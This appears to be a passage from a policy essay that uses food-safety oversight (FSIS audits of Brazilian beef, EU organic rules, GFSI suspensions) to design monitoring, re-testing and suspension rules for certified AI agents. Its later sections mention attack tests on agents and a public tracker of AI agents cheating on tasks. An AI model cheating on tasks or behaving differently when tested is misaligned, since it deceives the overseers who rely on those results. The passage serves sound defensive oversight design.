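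The shortage of assessors would weaken the oversight body's main threat, which is to revoke a firm's accreditation. If it did this to one of three qualified firms, it would remove a third of the country's capacity, and developers would complain about the delay. It therefore needs penalties that leave firms operating. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half received 52,500. An oversight body that controls fees and assignments could do something similar, and keep revocation for firms that falsify their results.

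## Checking recognised schemes and withdrawing recognition

A scheme that deserved recognition at first can get worse. Its owner may lose good staff, its auditors may start to hurry, or the products they certify may change. The recognition body has to notice this and be able to withdraw recognition without harming certificate holders more than necessary. In food, later checks have been less reliable than the initial review.

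### The inspector general's audit of 2017

The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined how the Food Safety and Inspection Service monitors countries whose meat inspection it has already judged equivalent. The inspector general's *Evaluation of Food Safety and Inspection Service’s Equivalency Assessments of Exporting Countries* called the system for initial decisions robust and found no public health concerns in the later checks, but concluded that weak monitoring increased the risk of unsafe imports.

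FSIS rated each country's performance, and the rating determined how often it should visit. In July 2015, 31 countries were eligible to export, but FSIS could at first produce ratings for only 22 of them. Once it had found the rest, the inspector general compared the policy with the visits FSIS made in the financial years 2012 to 2015:

| Rating | Countries | Visits required | Visits made |
|---|---|---|---|
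| "Adequate" (the lowest) | 24 | Every year | FSIS visited none of them every year |
| "Average" | 7 | Every two years | FSIS kept to this for three |
| "Well-performing" | 0 | Every three years | – |

FSIS's policy of yearly visits also conflicted with its policy of generally not visiting a country within a year of publishing the previous audit report. If the report was late, yearly visits were impossible. For example, FSIS audited one low-rated country in June 2014 and published the report in January 2016, so the next visit could not normally take place before January 2017.

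The inspector general's staff watched FSIS auditors in Northern Ireland and Denmark. The auditors skipped some planned steps for lack of time, such as verifying that laboratories had calibrated their scales. They also left checklist boxes blank both when they found no problem and when they hadn't looked, so readers could not tell which had happened. One auditor asked for six months of records and another for 30 or 90 days, because FSIS gave no instructions on sampling and required no formal training.

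Record-keeping was poor in the office too. FSIS listed ten requests from countries to change a single inspection procedure, but the inspector general counted 13. Only five of the ten had records that supported the decision dates on FSIS's lists. One country had removed 55 plants from its list of approved exporters, 52 of them on the same day, and FSIS did not know when or why. An official blamed a clerical error that the country had since corrected, but FSIS's website still showed the plants as removed.

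Some of these problems were old. USDA OIG checked seven recommendations from 2008 that FSIS had agreed to carry out, and found that FSIS's current procedures did not include four of them. FSIS had written three of the four into a manual, but left them out when it replaced the manual in 2015. A recognition body can fix a fault and then accidentally reintroduce it when it rewrites its procedures.

FSIS objected to several findings, arguing that its experts tailor each visit to the country and that the inspector general should not call a visit inadequate just because its report was less detailed. The inspector general accepted that visits could be tailored but replied that auditors had not recorded why they left steps out. This is convincing, since an undocumented decision to skip a check looks the same as forgetting it. FSIS also pointed out that some eligible countries ship nothing to the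 United States, so a missed visit there may not matter. That is fair for China, which had not shipped any products, but the 24 countries that should have had yearly visits also included Canada, Australia and Brazil.

The inspector general made eight recommendations and had settled five with FSIS when the audit came out. One of the other three was that countries should promptly tell FSIS when they remove a plant, and why. FSIS offered to recommend that countries do this "within a reasonable period of time" and said it would need a new regulation to require it. The inspector general wanted a specific time limit.

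FSIS later rewrote its instructions as *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*, which sorts countries by risk and schedules visits within 24, 30 or 36 months. Newly admitted countries get a visit within a year. If an auditor will have too little time, a team decides in advance which checks are essential. However, the three-year limit runs from the publication of the last report, not from the last visit, so the country whose report took until January 2016 could have waited until January 2019, more than four and a half years after its previous visit. The new instructions also allow for countries that give no date for a plant's removal.

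### What inspectors found in Brazilian beef

Brazil was one of the 24 low-rated countries. It had long sold processed beef to the United States, and in 2015 it asked to add fresh beef. FSIS first judged that Brazil's written programme for controlling dangerous *E. coli* was equivalent, then sent auditors in November. They visited 11 of the 25 plants certified for export, including five that planned to ship fresh beef. FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2016) found no systemic fault that made Brazil's existing exports an immediate threat to public health.

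One warning sign was that Brazil took 109 days on average to reply when FSIS found a violation at the border, though FSIS asks for a reply within 30 days. Another was that Brazil's procedure gave the plants and regional offices up to 30 days to respond, which left the ministry no time to study their answers before the deadline. The auditors used a government website to confirm that the state employed and paid all the meat inspectors, which ruled out one conflict of interest but not bribery.

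In 2016 USDA announced that Brazil's system remained equivalent and that fresh beef could safely enter. In March 2017 Brazilian police exposed a scheme in which meat companies allegedly bribed inspectors. Consumer groups urged FSIS to ban Brazilian meat, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Safe Food Coalition Commends USDA Decision to Halt Fresh Beef Imports* (2017). FSIS instead began examining every shipment.

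The US Department of Agriculture suspended all imports of fresh beef from Brazil on 22 June 2017. By then FSIS, its inspection service, had refused 11% of Brazil's fresh beef, compared with 1% of shipments from the rest of the world, according to USDA's *Perdue* (2017). It had turned back 106 lots of Brazilian beef products, about 1.9 million pounds, and none of the rejected meat reached American shops. Inspectors found abscesses, foreign material or stomach contents in 45 lots of beef trimmings.

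Comparing 11% with 1% probably exaggerates the difference, because FSIS was inspecting Brazilian meat more intensively. Between October 2012 and August 2015, it checked the labels and certificates on 162 million pounds of Brazilian meat but examined only 36 million pounds, or 22%, more closely. If it examined a similar share from other countries, and the 1% refers to all their shipments, the comparable rate for those countries would be between 4% and 5%, still less than half of Brazil's.

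Brazil's deputy agriculture minister said the abscesses were reactions to vaccines and posed no health risk. He suggested the ban might have commercial motives, but also admitted flaws in Brazil's inspections. Fortune's *Brazil Defends Beef After U.S. Bans It Over Abscesses and Inspection Failure* (2017) reported that the EU and Canada had also turned back Brazilian beef, which makes a purely American motive less likely. Even if vaccines caused every abscess, Brazilian inspectors should have removed the affected meat.

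FSIS auditors had gone back to Brazil in May 2017, while the extra border checks were under way. This time they found systemic faults, which FSIS listed in its *Final Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2017). The ministry had no procedure for identifying conflicts of interest between inspectors and plants. It did not verify that inspectors carried out their duties, and the inspectors did not examine carcasses well enough to keep contaminated meat out.

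The earlier review covered the written programme, which described what inspectors should do, and auditors also visited the plants. But inspectors may behave better while a foreign auditor is watching. Border checks later showed what inspectors had missed, but the review could not include them because Brazil had not yet begun to export fresh beef. An AI recognition body also has little to test when a new scheme has certified few products, so it should plan its first product tests for soon after recognition.

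Fresh beef for the United States made up only 1% of Brazil's beef exports, but the head of the Brazilian exporters' association called American approval "a passport to other markets", such as Japan. One importing country's mistake can therefore spread to others that rely on its judgement.

The suspension lasted two years and eight months. An audit in June 2019 still found systemic faults. FSIS limited a follow-up audit in January 2020 to the two parts of the system where those faults lay (FSIS, 2020). That audit found no systemic faults, and FSIS lifted the suspension in February.

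The campaign group Food & Water Watch had asked FSIS to remove Brazil from the list of eligible countries, arguing that examining every shipment undermined the idea of equivalence. FSIS (2020) replied that it already checks the labels and certificates of all imports and increases other checks when a country's system has deficiencies. The group is right that an importer who must examine everything is no longer relying on the exporter's inspectors. As a temporary measure, though, the examinations gave FSIS the evidence to decide whether it could still rely on those inspectors. Brazil's processed meat also continued to enter under closer inspection, so FSIS didn't have to either trust the whole system or reject it.

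### Why the EU stopped accepting equivalent organic standards

The EU found it difficult to check many foreign rules, so it accepted fewer of them. Under its old system for organic food, a certification body in Peru, for example, could certify local farms against its own standard if the European Commission had judged that standard equivalent. Regulation (EU) 2018/848, which has applied since January 2022, requires such bodies to certify farms against the EU's own rules. The old recognitions expired at the end of 2024, with some extra time for exporters who still held old certificates. The EU can still accept a whole country's organic rules as equivalent through a trade agreement.

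The EU's stated reasons were fair competition and consumers' trust in the label. Dozens of certification bodies had used their own versions of the rules, so two farms could sell under the same European logo while following different requirements. With one set of rules, the Commission no longer has to track changes in each private standard.

Much of the cost falls on small farms in poorer countries. They often share a certificate through a cooperative, which inspects its own members. The new rules limit these groups to 2,000 members and restrict membership mainly to farms that have up to five hectares or sell up to €25,000 of organic produce a year. A coffee cooperative with 5,000 members would need to form at least three groups, each a separate legal entity with its own internal inspections. Farmers also lose some freedom to use methods that suit their climate but differ from European practice.

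Requiring compliance with a single set of rules makes comparison easier but doesn't ensure that anyone follows them. Brazil's inspectors missed or ignored bad meat, and they could have done so under American rules too. An AI recognition body that can't keep up with changes in many schemes might reasonably require one set of clauses, but it would still have to test certified products.

### GFSI's yearly monitoring

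GFSI checks each recognised scheme every year. In its handbook, GFSI (2024) requires the scheme owner to declare changes in its ownership, rules and organisation. Twice a year, a reviewer examines the records of at least five audits, and the reviewer also visits the owner's office once. The reviewer chooses the audits, and the owner has two weeks to send the files. If the owner doesn't correct a fault in time, the reviewer refers the case to GFSI for possible sanctions.

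Ten audits is a very small sample for a large scheme. International Featured Standards (IFS), which German retailers often require, had more than 23,000 active certificates and 82 certification bodies in early 2023, so the two reviews could cover at most ten of those bodies. If 2% of audits were seriously deficient, a random sample of ten would include at least one only 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The reviewer would need about 150 files for a 95% chance of including one. Choosing files by risk and visiting the office improve the odds, and GFSI enlarges the sample after credible complaints. But the reviewers read records rather than inspect food, so GFSI has no equivalent of the border checks that exposed the problem in Brazil.

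When GFSI publishes a new version of its benchmark, recognised schemes must repeat the whole recognition process. They normally have nine months to apply, though GFSI extended the latest deadline. Changes then take a long time to reach certification bodies. GFSI published its current benchmark in November 2024, and the owner of the FSSC 22000 scheme published a matching version in May 2026. UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026), which explains how certification bodies can move their accreditation to that version, came out in late August, 21 months after the benchmark. According to ZHAW, the owner of BRCGS instead amended its existing standards and gave certified sites 11 weeks to prepare.

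### Two suspensions

GFSI suspended IFS for three months on 8 December 2022, announcing that IFS had breached GFSI's benchmark, its governance rules and the contract between them. GFSI gave the detailed grounds only to IFS, because it does not comment publicly on open cases. According to IFS, GFSI complained that IFS had shared too little information about a case involving a factory, a certification body and a regulator's investigation. IFS called the decision "unfounded and arbitrary" and listed five e-mails it had sent about the case. An appeal committee unanimously upheld the suspension, but it did not meet until 13 February, when more than two-thirds of the suspension had passed.

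A retailer who read both statements could not tell whether IFS's audits had become unsafe or its staff had been slow to answer questions, although the two problems call for very different responses. GFSI could have protected the investigation and still published the general type of fault and whether it affected existing certificates.

GFSI reinstated IFS on 8 March 2023, after a GFSI reviewer audited the scheme. Existing certificates kept their recognition, but audits done during the suspension never gained it, as GFSI (2023) confirmed. If IFS's audits were spread evenly over the year, about 5,700 factories were audited during the three-month suspension. A factory audited in January could therefore hold an unrecognised certificate until the following year, even if its auditor had done excellent work.

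Buyers may have limited the damage from the suspension by continuing to accept IFS certificates. IFS assured companies that European retailers would do so. *GFSI Steering Committee Sanctions IFS*, a notice from the certification body LRQA, passed on this assurance but advised clients to ask their customers whether they would accept an audit from the suspension period. The notice also offered audits under three rival schemes. If retailers did accept the certificates, factories were better off, but the suspension put less pressure on IFS.

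GFSI suspended its recognition of the Equitable Food Initiative (EFI), which certifies farms, on 7 June 2024 because EFI's programme no longer met the benchmark. EFI's board later decided to withdraw before GFSI had expelled it, and recognition ended on 23 May 2025, according to GFSI.

Farms with earlier EFI certificates kept their recognised status until the certificates expired. Others had to apply to another scheme if their customers required recognition. GFSI's *FAQ Document* (2024) bases recognition on the audit date, so a farm that EFI audited in May 2024 would have a recognised certificate even if EFI issued it in late June. GFSI's later answers for certificate holders sometimes refer to the issue date and sometimes to the audit date, so a customer could easily misjudge whether such a farm's certificate is recognised.

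Letting old certificates run until they expire avoids sudden disruption, but it assumes that the scheme was sound until the day it was suspended. If the scheme owner had neglected its auditors for the year before, certificates issued that year would still be recognised, while one from a careful audit the week after the suspension would not.

### What should trigger a review of an AI certificate

A body that recognises AI assurance schemes has to monitor both individual certificates and whole schemes. FSIS makes a similar distinction when it finds violations. Its staff consider whether the violations come from one plant or several, and whether they resemble earlier findings. If one AI agent fails, its supplier may be at fault, but failures among several suppliers with different assessors suggest that the scheme's tests are too weak.

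The buyers in the earlier examples could agree on these triggers. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Trigger | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | An assessor repeats the attack tests on the new version | Before release |
| The supplier gives the agent a new tool or data source | An assessor checks access rights and attacks the agent through the new tool | Before release |
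| A serious incident, such as a leak of patient records | The supplier reports it, and a different assessor looks for the cause | Report in 3 days, findings in 30 |
| The benchmark or the scheme's standard changes | The scheme owner lists which certificates lack the new requirements | Three months for critical clauses, the next audit for others |
| Several certified agents fail re-tests | The recognition body reviews the scheme | Start within a week |
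| The scheme changes owner or the way it grants certificates | The recognition body re-examines its independence | Before the change takes effect |

The first two rules need an exception for urgent repairs. If a supplier discovers that strangers can read patients' records, it should fix the agent immediately and have it tested within a week. The supplier also has to know when its model changes. If it rents the model from a developer, it should have a contract that guarantees notice of updates, or be able to stay on a fixed version until an assessor has tested the next one.

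An incident should not automatically end a certificate, because suppliers that expect to lose their certificates whenever they report a leak have a reason to report fewer. A supplier could keep its certificate, marked as under review, if it reports a leak promptly and repairs the cause. It would lose the certificate if it hid the leak.

### Yearly certificates and two-month-old models

A yearly certificate suits a factory that uses the same equipment all year, but it is less suited to an AI agent, because the model inside the agent may change several times in that period.

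Suppose the supplier of the customer-service agent switches to a new model every two months. A test on the first day of a yearly certificate covers the model in use for only two of the twelve months. Quarterly tests are better but still leave large gaps:

| Months | Model in use | Status under quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | First | Tested at month 0 |
| 2–3 | Second | Untested |
| 3–4 | Second | Tested at month 3 |
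| 4–6 | Third | Never tested, because its successor arrives at month 6 |

The pattern then repeats, so customers use an untested model half the time. Monthly tests could still leave a new model untested for up to a month. Only a test before each release covers every version from its first day.

Such tests can be expensive. If each takes one day at €2,000, testing six releases a year costs €12,000, as much as the six-day core audit in the earlier examples. The supplier may then skip releases, including some that would have made the agent safer. Automated attack tests would keep the price down, and human attackers could concentrate on releases where the model or its access to data has changed substantially.

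Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so yearly surveillance audits are reasonable even when the company releases models more often. Buyers make a mistake only if they treat the certificate as evidence about a newly released model.

### Re-tests without warning

Tests before release still depend on the scheme and its assessors, whom suppliers usually pay, so the recognition body needs its own evidence. It could buy access to certified agents as an ordinary customer, using invented patient records, and attack the agents without notice. Suppliers would agree to this in their contracts but would not know when it happened or which account belonged to a tester. A supplier that knew could route the testers to a more cautious version of its agent.

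The re-test, like the back-checks on assessors, has to allow for chance, so a single successful attack can't be grounds for withdrawing recognition. Suppose the hospital accepts an attack success rate of 1%, and an agent fails the re-test if eight or more of 300 independent attacks succeed. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would fail the re-test about one time in 100, while an agent with a true rate of 5% would fail it about 98 times in 100.

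The recognition body could re-test 20 agents from each scheme every quarter and review the scheme if four or more fail. If 5% of a scheme's certified agents would fail the re-test, the chance of triggering a review is less than 2% in any one quarter and about 6% over a year. If 25% would fail, the chance is 77% in one quarter and 95% over two. These figures assume a random sample. The recognition body can also re-test agents it has reason to suspect, but it should leave those results out of the count because they would make the scheme look worse than it is.

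Twenty agents is also a large number for a new scheme. If the scheme has certified only 15, the recognition body can test them all and should examine each failure individually, since percentages mean little with so few agents.

### The register and the transition rule

Buyers need to find out about a failed re-test or a suspension before they rely on a certificate. A public register could show:

- the agent, the model version and the tools that the assessor tested
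- the dates of the last test and the last change
- whether each check found no problem, found a problem or did not take place
- whether the certificate is valid, under review, suspended or withdrawn, and since when
- the reason for any suspension, at least in general terms.

The third item avoids FSIS's ambiguous blank boxes, and the last two provide the dates and reasons that FSIS often lacked when countries removed plants. The register should also keep withdrawn certificates visible so that a buyer can distinguish an agent that lost its certificate from one that never applied. The recognition body can publish details of a weakness after it is repaired, because publishing them earlier would help attackers.

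When a scheme loses recognition, what happens to its existing certificates should depend on the reason. If the owner failed to send documents or changed its governance, the certified agents are probably no more dangerous than before, so their certificates can remain valid until they expire or the next trigger occurs. If the scheme's tests missed serious weaknesses, every certificate based on those tests is doubtful, whatever its date, and GFSI's rule would be too lenient.

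The recognition body could make the doubtful certificates provisional and have assessors from another recognised scheme re-test the agents, starting with the riskiest. If 200 agents are affected and the available assessors can test five a week, the work would take 40 weeks, so agents with access to medical records should come first and those that only give opening hours last. Until an agent passes, the hospital using it could cut off its access to records and let it answer only general questions. Suppliers whose agents pass would get a full certificate from the date of the new test. The failed scheme's owner should pay for these tests, and its recognition contract should say so from the start.

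Contracts also need a rule for work in progress. When the United States suspended imports of fresh Brazilian beef, about 120 containers of Brazilian meat were already on their way there by sea. An AI supplier may similarly be halfway through an audit when the scheme loses recognition. The supplier should be able to transfer the finished checks to another assessor, who can reuse those that the fault did not affect.

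If there are only two or three recognised schemes, the recognition body may hesitate to suspend one that deserves it, because suppliers would have to turn to its competitors and pay what they charge. Suspending only part of the scheme, as the United States did with Brazil's fresh beef, could make the decision easier. For example, a scheme might lose recognition for agents that handle medical records and keep it for other agents.

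### Public test results as a border check

Others already test AI models and publish the results. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, runs a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

Such a tracker is somewhat like border inspection, because the testers examine behaviour instead of procedures and apply the same scenarios to every developer's models. The results also support a review whenever a supplier changes its model. In an invented example, a supplier might switch from a model that cheats in 1% of runs to one that cheats in 50% without changing its management system or incident plan.

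But border inspectors examine the meat that people will eat, whereas the tracker tests models in Gray Swan's scenarios, not the hospital's agent with its own instructions, tools and patient database. Cheating is also only one kind of failure, so a good score is little evidence about leaks. A model that rarely cheats may still reveal a patient's record when an attacker asks cleverly. A supplier may also have controls that stop a less reliable model from doing harm.

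The published scores can't show whether a certification scheme works either. If certified agents scored higher than others, it might be because careful suppliers choose both better models and certification. To isolate the effect of certification, a tester would have to compare certified and uncertified agents that use the same model for similar work, preferably before and after certification.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in demand for AI security. Developers benefit from doing well on any prominent ranking, so they may train their models on scenarios they know. A recognition body should therefore check whether tests by several organisations show the same pattern.

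For now, a bad result on a public tracker should prompt a re-test of certified agents that use the model, but should not by itself suspend a certificate. The hospital and the other buyers could get closer to a border check by paying Gray Swan or a university laboratory to run secret scenarios on the certified agents they use. They would also have to agree beforehand to disconnect any agent that fails, because FSIS's inspections protected consumers only by keeping rejected meat out of the country.
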